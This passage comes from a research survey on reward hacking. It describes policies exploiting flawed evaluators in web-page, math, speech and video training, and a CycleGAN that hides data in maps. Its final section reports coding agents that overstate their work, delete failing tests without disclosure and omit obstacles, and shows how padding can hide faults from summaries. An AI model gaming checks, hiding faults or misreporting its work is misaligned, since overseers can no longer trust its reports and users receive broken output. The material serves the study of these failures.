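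The team then repeated the run with the same starting model, data and schedule, changing only the reward, which now included a program that operates each page and records whether anything responds. This time the game score rose by 5.8 points. This is good evidence that the original reward caused the earlier decline, though it comes from a single pair of runs.

The team also had two 27-billion-parameter models, one from before the change and one trained with the new reward. The table gives game scores for both model sizes, all measured with the new reward.

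| Model | Before web-page training | After training on the old reward | After training on the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 48.0 | 37.3 | 54.5 |
| 27 billion parameters | 54.6 | 18.8 | 57.6 |

The scores for the 4-billion-parameter model give changes of −10.7 and +6.5. The team reports −12.1 and +5.8, which differ slightly but have the same signs.

The larger model had lost about 36 points, but its score from the old judge had fallen by only 9.7. Someone relying on that judge would have seen a mediocre result on one page type rather than a collapse. The damage was also hard to see in the average score, because games make up only 60 of the 500 test cases. The model trained on the old reward still averaged 59.6, against 63.7 for its counterpart, and would have been slightly ahead without the games. It did better than its counterpart on code exercises and structured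 learning pages, and training seems to have harmed only the pages whose main value doesn't show in a screenshot.

The benchmark uses the same scoring system as the new training reward. A model trained on that reward should score higher on the benchmark, so the rise to 57.6 is weak evidence of better games. The other model's large drop, to 18.8, is stronger evidence of worse games, because neither that model nor the one it started from had been trained with this scoring system.

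### How the team measured interaction

The probe loads each page in a browser, operates its buttons, sliders and other controls, and records what changes. The first version compared the page's text and layout before and after each action. This worked for simple pages but failed for many simulations, which draw their content on a canvas while the surrounding text updates on a timer. The probe counted the timer's updates as responses to its actions, and this artefact meant that a simulation could pass even if its controls did nothing.

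The current version records the drawing commands themselves. It first notes which commands appear during a fixed interval without input, then operates the controls and counts only new kinds of commands. It also presses likely start buttons before taking screenshots, so that the visual judges don't mark a simulation as blank just because it hasn't started.

Measuring interaction wasn't enough, because a good appearance could compensate for controls that didn't work. The reward is 1 minus a weighted average of defect scores. The weights, which total 1.2, are 0.4 for visual quality, 0.3 for content, 0.3 for interaction and 0.1 for each of two checks on narrower screens. A page with no working controls and no other defects would lose 0.3/1.2 and score 0.75. That is higher than the score of a fully working page with a defect score of 0.4 on everything else, which would lose (0.9 × 0.4)/1.2 and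 score 0.70.

The team therefore gives zero to pages that are clearly inert, such as one where every control the probe could operate did nothing, or a simulation whose canvas stays blank after the start button is pressed. In a sample of 128 pages with human ratings, the rule gave zero to 18, of which the human rater had given some credit to 13. The team accepts this disagreement because partial credit would reward the policy for producing such pages.

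An ordinary check of the judge against human ratings might have revealed little. In the same sample, the rank correlation between the automatic scores and the human ratings was 0.741 with the visual and content judges alone, and adding the probe, the zero rule and the checks on narrower screens raised it only to 0.749. Dead pages with excellent screenshots were probably uncommon in this sample, because the pages came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, or at least had not been selected for producing pages that looked good but didn't work. An evaluator can agree well with people on such a sample and still be unsafe to train against.

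The probe can't complete some tasks, such as dragging a card to the correct slot, so the team excludes those controls from the response statistics. Otherwise, good games would fail the check because the probe couldn't play them. But the exclusion means that a game with broken dragging may pass, and a later policy could learn to favour such games.

The team also tested pages by hand, and found 6 of 24 unusable before the change and 3 of 30 after it. Two pages couldn't be opened at all before the change, compared with none after, and all eight games tested after it were playable on entry. The results improved, as expected, but the two rounds used different prompts and the team did the testing internally. With samples this small, a fall from 25% to 10% could easily be due to chance.

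Results were more mixed on an external benchmark that covers 127 computer-science topics and compares the structure of each page's interactions with an expert-approved design. The 27-billion-parameter model scored 57.96 when trained on the old reward and 57.50 when trained on the new one. A separate browser check found 116 error-free pages from the old-reward model and 123 from the new-reward model. The new reward may therefore have made pages more reliable without improving the design of their interactions, at least outside games.

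### Repairs that opened other gaps

When one exploit was fixed, the policy often found another. The slide reward in *CogEvol* went through five versions, and the team says each one fixed something the policy had just learned to exploit. For example, geometric rules penalised badly drawn charts, so the model began to imitate charts with styled text, which the chart rules didn't cover. The team then added a penalty for fake charts.

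An evaluator that tests interaction can fail to check appearance. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to build web pages, mostly small games. An agent used each page for up to eight turns. A vision-language model judged every action from screenshots taken before and after it, then combined these judgments into a score for the page.

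With this reward alone, the model's games worked better but looked worse. Wang and colleagues found that the policy simplified its visual design and left out features, while keeping a few interactions that the judge could easily confirm. The decline was visible in the screenshots, so the problem lay more in the evaluator than in the intermediary. The evaluator gave too little weight to appearance when a page worked well.

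They added what they call a visual anchor. Before training, a stronger model, GPT-5.5, builds a reference page for each request. A judge then compares the best screenshot of the policy's page with the best screenshot of the reference page. If the policy's page looks clearly worse, the judge assigns a penalty D of up to 100, and if it looks as good or better, D is zero. With R for the interaction score, also out of 100, the reward is

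(R − D)/100

The table shows scores from a separate game benchmark. The last row shows scores with an added technique that traces which parts of the code ran during each successful action and gives those parts more of the credit.

| Training reward | Appearance | Function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.5 | 56.1 | 68.8 |
| Interaction judge | 71.3 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Interaction judge and GPT-5.5 reference | 82.3 | 58.2 | 70.3 |
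| As above, with credit for the code that ran | 87.5 | 63.2 | 75.3 |

Adding the anchor restored appearance but erased about half of the gain in function. Only the final addition raised both well above their starting levels. The trade-off was not visible on a separate benchmark of conventional websites, where accuracy rose from 48.8 to 52.2 with the interaction judge alone, even as the games lost ten points for appearance. The benchmark's tests mostly check individual operations, so a plainer page could still pass them.

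The quality of the references mattered too. When Wang and colleagues used the model's own pages from before training as references, this worked almost as well at first, with a total score of 70.0, but several measures declined later in training. Scores with GPT-5.5 references held up better. A weak reference allows the policy to get worse in ways that the comparison doesn't penalise. The anchor also uses only the best screenshot from each page. This avoids penalising start screens and momentary glitches, but it means that one attractive moment could be enough for a good score.

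If the reward doesn't depend on how the page looks, the policy may produce a blank page. *BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write small web applications with React, a JavaScript library. One version of the reward used only a compiler, which translates the code into a form the browser can run, and a linter, which looks for common programming mistakes. These checks require very little computation. The share of applications that compiled rose to about 74%, but independent ratings of their appearance stagnated.

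Many of the outputs compiled but displayed a blank page. In one response to a request for a crop rotation planner, the policy wrote a heading and two labelled input boxes, left two pieces of text unclosed, and filled the rest with repeated, meaningless words. The tools still accepted the file. "Compiled" in this experiment meant that the application also rendered without an error, but a browser can render an empty page without an error.

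Yang and colleagues restored the gains in quality by adding a language model that reads the source code and rates whether it does what the user asked. A judge of screenshots further improved layout and legibility, but they considered it optional. The source-code judge could detect that the application was missing, which the compiler and linter could not, because they checked only whether the file obeyed certain rules.

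Adding visual feedback carelessly made training less stable. In one version, a vision-language model received the screenshot and the code together, and a single call both scored the screenshot and identified the lines of code at fault. At full weight, the compile rate ended training about 24 percentage points below its peak. Another version scored the screenshot without access to the code and identified the lines at fault only afterwards. Its compile rate fell by only 2 points. Most of these experiments used a single random seed, so the exact differences may not repeat.

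### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to give no reward when rendering fails. In *ReLook*, the reward for a web page is zero if any of its three screenshots is invalid. This stops a policy from getting a good score for plausible code that doesn't render.

The measured benefit was modest. On one benchmark, training with the visual judge raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 21.59 to 24.89, and adding the zero rule raised it to 25.84. The rule also has a drawback early in training. If all eight attempts at a task fail to render, they all score zero, and the policy learns nothing from comparing them. The team tried to limit this by explicitly telling the model to write code that a browser could run. The share of valid renders rose from about 40% at the start of training to about 80% by the end.

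Scoring failed renders as zero wouldn't have stopped the other exploits described here, because the one-pixel SVG, the captioned pictures and the attractive games with broken buttons all rendered successfully. A blank page can also produce a valid screenshot, so the judge still has to notice that it is blank. The zero rule in *CogEvol* is stricter because a page can load correctly and still fail, but it depends on a probe that can operate the page's controls.

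*ReLook* also shows how a penalty can discourage the behaviour designers want. The model could revise its page after feedback, but some revisions made it worse. When the team penalised these failures, the model avoided the penalty by revising less often. The team replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts a revision only if it scores higher than every earlier version, with up to ten tries. This raised the benchmark score from 25.84 to 27.88. Picking the highest of several scores can favour pages that the judge happens to overrate. However, the benchmark used a different judge from the one in training, so such errors are less likely to explain the whole gain.

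When the task is to copy an image, the evaluator can compare the policy's rendering with the original in detail, but a general measure of image similarity may not be enough. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses DINO, a vision model that converts images into lists of numbers, to compare a chart with a model's attempt to reproduce it. The similarity was above 0.99, even though the copy had errors in its colour scale, bubble positions and vertical axis. DINO's training makes it insensitive to small changes that don't affect what an object is, but in a chart, moving a bubble slightly changes the data.

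Comparing a table's markup with the correct markup, instead of comparing images, can give an incorrect table a high score and penalise different code that draws exactly the same table. In another example, a table scored 0.92 out of 1 on such a measure despite errors in its header structure and numbers.

Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to list the differences between two rendered images, with a location and severity for each. They collected examples by inserting known errors into correct code and by gathering mistakes from weaker models. A stronger model labelled the differences, and further checks removed labels that didn't match the images or the code. During reinforcement learning, the reward has two parts:

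reward = 1 if the code renders, plus a fidelity score between 0 and 1

The fidelity score starts at 1 and falls as the total severity of the errors rises relative to the worst attempt in the batch. Unlike the multiplicative rule in *ReLook*, this gives a poor drawing substantial credit just for rendering. The credit matters less as training proceeds, because the algorithm compares attempts with each other, and a bonus that every attempt receives cancels out.

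On a benchmark for turning charts into code, the starting model averaged 69.6. Training with DINO similarity raised this to 76.1, and training with the new reward model raised it to 78.0. For a second model, already specialised in this kind of task, the corresponding scores were 67.4, 72.5 and 77.5. The coarse similarity reward helped despite its blind spots, but the new reward model's more detailed comparison helped more. Liu and colleagues treat the early flattening of the similarity reward as a sign of reward hacking, but this is weak evidence because rewards also flatten when a policy has learned what it can. Their results on tables are more persuasive, because policies trained on the text or similarity rewards did worse than the model they started from.

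A detailed comparison needs a reliable target, such as the original chart when the task is to reproduce one. A new game has no such target, so the visual anchor provides a substitute. Its penalty is one-sided, so the policy can choose a different design as long as it looks no worse. Neither kind of comparison can show from still images alone that a game works, so the evaluator has to operate the game or examine its code. Screenshots of an agent using a computer have the same limitation.

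## How can a policy exploit a parser or a learned decoder?

A program that checks mathematics answers works in three steps. It extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it by removing differences in notation that shouldn't matter, and compares the resulting string with a reference answer. Each step can let a wrong answer through.

Extraction goes wrong when it picks up a number that the response didn't offer as its answer. Suppose the correct answer is 18, and a response reaches 18 halfway through but then subtracts 6 and concludes 12. A lenient rule that searches the whole response for the reference answer will accept it, and a policy trained on that rule could score higher by listing many numbers. Normalisation goes wrong when it makes different answers identical. A routine that deletes commas so that 1,000 matches 1000 also turns the pair 1,2 into 12. The parser that dropped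 the exponent from a² made a similar mistake. In the comparison step, a tolerance meant for rounding can accept a wrong whole number, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

### How the extraction rule changes measured progress

A small experiment compared three extraction rules on the same 500 responses from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to school-level word problems. Another language model first identified the final answer each response actually gave, and 140 of these answers were correct.

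| Extraction rule | Answers credited | Wrong answers among them | Correct answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer appears anywhere | 192 | 57 | 5 |
| Last number in the response | 133 | 5 | 12 |
| Number inside the requested answer tags | 46 | 2 | 96 |

One training run then used the tag rule as its reward. Over 100 steps, the share of answers that earned the reward nearly tripled, from 10% to 27%, but accuracy under the last-number rule rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%. The share of responses with proper tags rose from 42% to 89%, so the model had mostly learned to put its answers where the checker would find them. This was useful, since the prompt asked for tags, but the model improved little at mathematics.

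In another run, the reward depended only on the tags. Every response soon had them, and accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%. Each run used a single random seed and a small test set, so differences of a few points mean little, but this drop was about 20 points.

### Most parsing errors reject correct answers

Xin tested four answer checkers on rewritten versions of 4,990 reference answers. The rewrites, such as adding a full stop, could not change an answer's meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on almost half of them. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Another checker crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the rewrites but accepted all the others. A training pipeline that scores a crash as zero would penalise those correct answers too.

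Gupta and Joshi found the same tendency across the literature. When a rule-based checker accepts a mathematics answer, it is right at least 99% of the time, but on average it accepts only 86% to 93% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Language models that act as judges tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. On the MATH-500 benchmark, one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none.

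This is fairly reassuring about ordinary answer checkers, because a policy can't earn undeserved reward from a false rejection. The exceptions tend to be checkers that test only part of what the designers wanted. In one task that Gupta and Joshi describe, models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether their output gave the right labels. Models trained on this reward often exploited the loophole, which nobody had planted, by listing the labels one by one instead of stating a rule. One model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

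### Random errors and learnable errors

A simple model shows why some checker errors do little harm. Let r* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The false-positive rate ρ+ is the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate ρ− is the chance that it rejects a correct one. A wrong answer then earns ρ+ on average, and a correct answer earns 1 − ρ−. One formula covers both cases:

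expected reward = ρ+ + (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)r*

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, a wrong answer earns 0.1 on average and a correct one earns 0.9. The gap is 0.8, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. Training algorithms that subtract the average score of a group of attempts cancel the constant ρ+, the rate at which wrong answers are accepted. The errors therefore shrink the learning signal to 0.8 of its size, but training still favours correct answers. GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, which changes the exact factor. When the two error rates add up to 1, the signal disappears, and beyond that point training favours wrong answers.

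Experiments partly agree with this. Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning. The type of error can also matter. In a coding experiment where the signal had shrunk to 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives.

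The formula assumes that the error rates stay fixed whatever the policy does. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer, plus any wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, and that 10% of the model's wrong answers contain it at first. An initial audit would measure ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0, which looks better than the previous checker. But if the policy learns to use the phrase every time, ρ+ rises to 1 and the signal falls to 1 − 1 − 0 = 0. Every answer then passes, so the reward no longer distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

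Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting such faults in a checker for decimal sums. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word, kept most of its sound arithmetic, and stopped improving at 64.3% correct, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Along with the word, the model had learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and this replaced the arithmetic.

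The measured error rate poorly predicted the damage. A checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one led to a plateau. Accepting errors on only one side halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the results were worse. Systematically rejecting correct answers did much less harm, though it also changed the models' behavior. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language-detection software.

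### When many questions accept the same wrong answer

Researchers disagree about whether training is robust to false positives or makes them worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of coding problems whose tests passed some incorrect programs. This inflated the training reward, but accuracy on held-out problems barely changed, and the share of incorrect programs that passed did not grow over 800 training steps. By contrast, a policy trained against a language-model judge that tended to reward generic opening phrases ended up producing "Thought Process:" as 94% of its outputs.

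Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose an explanation that could account for both results. They trained a tiny model with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. The task had only 64 questions and 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

For each question, the checker accepted the correct product and one designated wrong string, which was not the right answer to any question. The false-positive rate was therefore the same in every condition. The conditions differed in how many questions shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64. Before training, the model answered 44.1% of questions correctly, and 12.8% of its accepted answers were wrong (averaging over questions).

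If training reached the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, that 12.8% would not change. The penalty preserves the starting ratio between outputs with equal scores, as it did between real and apparent successes in the earlier worked example. Actual training moved the share in both directions:

| Training method | Wrong share of accepted answers, one question per string | Wrong share, all 64 questions share a string |
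|---|---|---|
| Adam, a standard optimiser | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Plain gradient ascent | 5.1% | 100% |

Under Adam, accuracy ended at 97.4% when each question had its own wrong string and 84.0% when all questions shared one. Under plain gradient ascent, it ended at 92.6% with separate strings and zero with a shared one. GRPO showed the same pattern. The share of wrong answers fell by about 10 percentage points with separate strings and rose by 66 with a shared one.

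The explanation is that all questions use the same parameters, so a lesson from one question affects the others. Let V be the proportion of the model's answers that the checker accepts, and let u be the proportion of questions on which it accepts a particular wrong string. On those questions, the string scores 1 − V above average. On the rest, it scores V below average. If all questions have equal influence, the overall push on the string is

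u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

With V at 0.5, a string that works on one question in 64 gets a push of about −0.48, and a string that works on every question gets +0.5. The threshold also rises as the model improves, so training can encourage a wrong answer early and suppress it later. This simplifies the result that Li and colleagues derive, in which a question counts for more if the model is likely to give the wrong string there. They also note that other influences on training are about as large.

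To test the explanation, they gave each question its own copy of the model, so that nothing learned on one question could affect another. The number of questions sharing a string then made almost no difference, and accuracy reached 95.9% even when all 64 shared one string. This is strong evidence that shared parameters cause the effect.

The direction of the drift is less certain than the comparison between the two ends. The 16.0% under Adam is the average of ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, half of which finished below the starting value of 12.8%. At a learning rate three times higher, all ten runs amplified the universal string, by 60 percentage points on average. At still higher rates, training amplified even strings that worked on only one question.

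A stronger KL penalty did not fix the problem. When each question had its own wrong string, a penalty of β = 0.3 removed the helpful suppression and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a checker that accepted both a universal wrong string and a separate wrong string for each question. One repair blocked the universal string and the other blocked all the separate strings, and each removed the same number of errors. Blocking the universal string raised accuracy by 8 points more than the other repair at the standard learning rate and by 38 points more at the larger one. The checker's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so the difference would not have shown in the training scores.

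Both views in the debate could therefore be right about different errors. A weak test suite accepts particular wrong programs on a particular problem, and the other problems teach the model not to write them, but a judge that approves of "Thought Process:" does so on every problem. Li and colleagues only hypothesize this, since nobody has measured how widely errors are shared in those earlier experiments.

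Bugs in a parser or renderer seem more likely to resemble the second case, because the same code runs on every task. But a bug that drops exponents makes a different string acceptable on each task, and only the method of producing the string is the same. The experiment tested identical strings, so it doesn't show that training would amplify a shared method in the same way.

### What the training record can't reveal

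*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines when wrong answers that pass the checker displace correct ones. Let p be the proportion of answers that pass, and q the proportion of passing answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the proportion of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q), but the reward tracks p. If p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.5, correct answers fall from 42% to 40%.

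They derive a condition for q to grow. For each group of answers (correct, wrongly accepted and rejected), let s be the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that group more likely. In an idealised training process, q grows whenever

(s_wrong − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected) + q|s_wrong − s_correct|² > 0

The first term is positive when learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also makes wrongly accepted answers more likely relative to correct ones. The other term is never negative and grows with q, so accepted errors can make further accepted errors more likely.

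In a small simulation, the outcome depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 50%, correctness fell throughout training. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, so a team that checked the model only early in training would have missed the decline.

More data from the same checker would not show whether the answers it passes are correct. Two tasks can have the same prompts and checker, even though every passing answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The checker returns the same rewards in both, so training produces the same responses, scores and parameters. Moya and colleagues conclude that no monitor working only from this record can tell the tasks apart. The result assumes that the monitor has no outside knowledge of what makes an answer correct. A person who can do the task could often spot the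 errors by reading the responses, because they have that knowledge.

They also tested a language model on a task where it had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits correct and the earlier digits wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the model's answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

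This is one of the clearest demonstrations of information loss in a text pipeline, since even an expert who saw only the last two digits would have been fooled. But three in ten of the examples used to prepare the model demonstrated the shortcut, which made failure more likely, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would find one unaided. When Moya and colleagues properly checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct training, accuracy reached 95.2%.

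### When a learned model predicts the outcome

Some intermediaries are trained networks, whose mistakes are harder to list than a parser's rules. One example is a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. A robot's policy can practise inside a world model instead of the real world, so its score depends on predicted outcomes. If the model wrongly predicts that a glass stays upright when pushed, the policy may learn to push glasses.

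*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this failure in much the same way as earlier work defined a hackable proxy. The reward function stays the same, but the true world and the world model disagree about what actions lead to. Let J_true(π) be the average return of a policy π in the real world and J_model(π) its return in the world model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

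J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains every small variation of at least one member. On such a set, a world model is exploitable unless the policies rank exactly the same in the model as in reality, or all score equally in the model or in reality. The result also holds for the set of all nearly optimal policies, so considering only good policies doesn't help.

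World models are in one respect harder to make safe than reward functions. Earlier work offered a proof that some useful unhackable proxy reward exists for any finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition that the proof needs and that holds except in unusual cases. It also shows that world models have no equivalent guarantee.

These theorems count even a tiny disagreement about two policies. The paper therefore also asks when every disagreement must be small. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1, and that the world model misplaces at most a fraction δ of the probability when it predicts the next state. Let ε be the largest reversal the designer will tolerate, so that the model and reality never disagree about two policies by more than ε each. This is guaranteed as long as the policy looks no further ahead than

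H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

Here H is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that carry much weight in the policy's decisions. With ε = 1, the formula gives:

| Largest prediction error per step, δ | Safe horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 11 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 steps |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,001 steps |

Looking ten times further ahead requires predictions about a hundred times more accurate. The formula describes the worst case, and many world models with larger errors will still rank the relevant policies correctly. The paper is theoretical and covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't show how often training finds the reversals it proves exist.

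### Scoring images and video before or after decoding

The decoder in an image or speech generator produces the picture or recording that the user receives, whereas a world model's prediction only stands in for reality. A policy may therefore legitimately adapt to the decoder's quirks. The evaluator is more likely to go wrong if it scores something other than that output, such as the data before decoding or a transcript made afterwards.

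Video generators often work with latents, compressed arrays of numbers that a decoder later turns into frames. Scoring the latents directly avoids decoding every attempt. *CoRe* (2026) describes a video model trained against a fixed reward model that scored latents. The reward rose quickly, but the videos began to blur around step 15, had grid-like patterns by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100.

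Adding a second training objective that kept the model close to real videos slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of movement fell from 68.1 to 27.8 and a measure of image quality from 67.9 to 64.2. By step 500, the reward model was scoring generated latents higher than real ones.

*CoRe* attributes the blur and the grid to a fixed reward model that kept giving high scores as the generator moved away from the reward model's training data. That could also happen if the reward model scored decoded frames. The artifacts would have been obvious in the decoded video, but the latents determine the video, so the information was available to the reward model in some form.

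Something similar happens with finished images. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained with a wide range of rewards got high scores for unrealistic images with visible flaws. A careful person would notice these flaws, so the fault lies with the evaluator. Neither case isolates a policy that exploited an error in the decoder itself, and evidence for that kind of exploit remains limited.

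### Speech that a transcript can't distinguish

Speech provides better evidence, because a transcript plainly leaves things out. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean text-to-speech model for call-centre conversations. A speech recogniser transcribed the model's speech, and the reward depended on how well the transcript matched the intended text. The reward did not measure prosody, which is the rise and fall of the voice and the way it groups words into phrases.

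The researchers asked 27 people to compare pairs of recordings for naturalness and converted the 596 votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They also tried adding a reward for sounding like the target speaker and, separately, a method that learned from people's preferences between recordings.

| Training | Character error rate | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.90% | 1150 |
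| Transcript reward | 2.20% | 754 |
| Transcript and speaker-similarity reward | 42.63% | 879 |
| Human preferences, second round | 3.60% | 1190 |

The transcript reward made the speech easier for the recogniser to transcribe but much worse for people to listen to. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of nearly 400 points means listeners would prefer the original model about nine times out of ten. Pitch measurements confirmed that the voice had become flatter. The recogniser transcribed accurately throughout, but the reward did not depend on how lively the voice was.

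Adding the speaker-similarity reward often made the model keep going after it had spoken the text, which helps explain the very high error rate. The opposite happened in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025), where a speech model raised its reward by producing abruptly shorter token sequences, which cut the audio off early. The team reduced the problem by increasing the reward's influence gradually and controlling the learning rate more carefully.

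Rewards based on transcripts don't always do this kind of damage. *Optimising Neural Speech Codecs for 300bps Communication using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used one to improve a codec, a system that compresses and reconstructs speech. The word error rate fell from 4.64% to 3.55%, while speaker similarity did not change and an automatic estimate of naturalness rose slightly, from 4.12 to 4.16. Training with other recognisers also reduced the error rate, so the gain didn't depend on the weaknesses of one recogniser.

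The difference may arise because a codec starts from a real recording, which already has natural intonation, whereas a text-to-speech model has to generate it. The two projects also measured quality differently. These codec figures come from automatic measures, while only human listeners showed how bad the flat call-centre voice was.

### The maps that contained hidden photographs

An early example of a network exploiting a learned decoder comes from image translation. CycleGAN (2017) learns to convert between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and maps, without matched pairs. One network turns photographs into maps, and another turns the maps back into photographs. Training penalises any difference between the original photograph and the reconstruction, which is meant to make the map represent everything important in the photograph.

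*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) describes a model, trained on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, that met this requirement in another way. The first network hid details of the photograph in the map as pixel variations almost invisible to a person. The second network used these variations to rebuild the photograph, including details that the map didn't visibly show.

Here the map is the output y, the second network is the intermediary T, and training scores the reconstruction T(y). The excellent reconstruction was partly due to a code hidden in the map, although it was supposed to show that the map was informative. The analogy with reinforcement learning is limited because both networks trained together and could settle on a code through exact gradients. A policy facing a fixed decoder gets only scores, and would have to find a pattern that the decoder already responds to.

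The hidden signal also caused problems in medical imaging, where researchers used CycleGAN to generate images of cell nuclei. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) removes the signal with a filter that deletes the finest detail from each generated image, much as JPEG compression does. This also removes real detail, such as small bright spots inside the nuclei. The researchers accepted this loss because their task was to outline the nuclei, which doesn't require the spots.

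## What changes when the evaluator reads a summary?

A summary of an agent's work leaves out most of the record, whereas a transcript of a recording loses the voice but keeps the words. A long task can involve hundreds of actions, and the evaluator may get only a page about them. The effect on training depends on who decides what the summary includes.

The policy often decides what the summary says. Coding agents, for example, usually finish by reporting what they did. The whole output is then y = (a, r), where a is the agent's actions and r is its report, which need not be accurate. If the evaluator reads only the report, then T(a, r) = r, and a careful run gets the same score as a careless one with the same report.

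Alternatively, a separate model can read the record and write the summary. The policy can then influence the summary only through what it writes and does during the task, such as the comments in its code or the commands it runs. That influence can still be large. For example, if the policy discards its error messages, they won't appear in the log or in any summary of it.

### Agents' reports on their own work

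NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each final report with the transcript of the run. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files. In about four out of five of these incomplete runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. This means that in roughly half of all runs, the agent skipped files without disclosing it. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents missed them almost twice as often in runs where they overstated their work as in runs where they opened every file. Delegating work to subagents increased the number of files covered but did not stop the misleading reports.

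Severe cases are much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, an agent that was updating a set of tests removed one that kept failing. It mentioned the removal in its private reasoning, but told the user that it had converted the tests, without mentioning the deletion. The 2% figure and the earlier rate aren't directly comparable, because the earlier rate covers any undisclosed gap in a task that agents usually left unfinished, while the 2% covers only severe cases across all kinds of coding work.

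An agent's own account can also make a correct grade look wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes very tentative tests of an Anthropic model on tasks that tempt models to cheat. An automatic grader marked some runs as cheating, but the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded legitimate, so peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. The code actually used different numbers from the ones the model had described, which changed what the solution did.

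OpenAI found more omissions of this kind in its newest models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The system card calls these "known obstacles", according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so the models had the information and left it out. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

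This result does not by itself show reward hacking, because the tests measured what finished models leave out of their reports, not whether those omissions earned higher scores during training. Another possible explanation is that the models learned to be brief and dropped warnings along with padding. OpenAI also says that the new models use fewer output tokens on demanding tasks. The effect of the Codex instructions suggests that the models can report obstacles but often don't by default.

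### How much can a summary miss?

Suppose a run has 200 steps, 3 of them faulty, and a summary reports 20 steps chosen at random. The chance that it leaves out all three faulty steps is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) ≈ 0.73

Suppose three of a policy's 200 steps are faulty, and the evaluator reads a summary that reports 20 steps chosen at random. 73% of the time, the summary will include none of the faulty steps. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, it would have to report 126 steps. Random selection reveals common faults much more reliably. If 30 steps were faulty, a 20-step summary would miss them all only about 3% of the time.

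Random omissions do less harm in training than in judging a single run, because training averages over many runs. Suppose a run scores 1 if its summary shows no fault and 0 if it shows any. If summaries omit the fault 73% of the time, a faulty approach averages 0.73, so training still favours a careful approach that always succeeds and averages 1. But if the task is hard and the careful approach visibly fails 40% of the time, it averages only 0.6, and training favours the faulty one.

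The policy also controls how long the run is. If it adds 200 routine steps and the summary still reports only 20, the chance that the summary misses all three faults rises to 86%. Padding therefore helps hide faults even when the summariser ignores what the steps contain.

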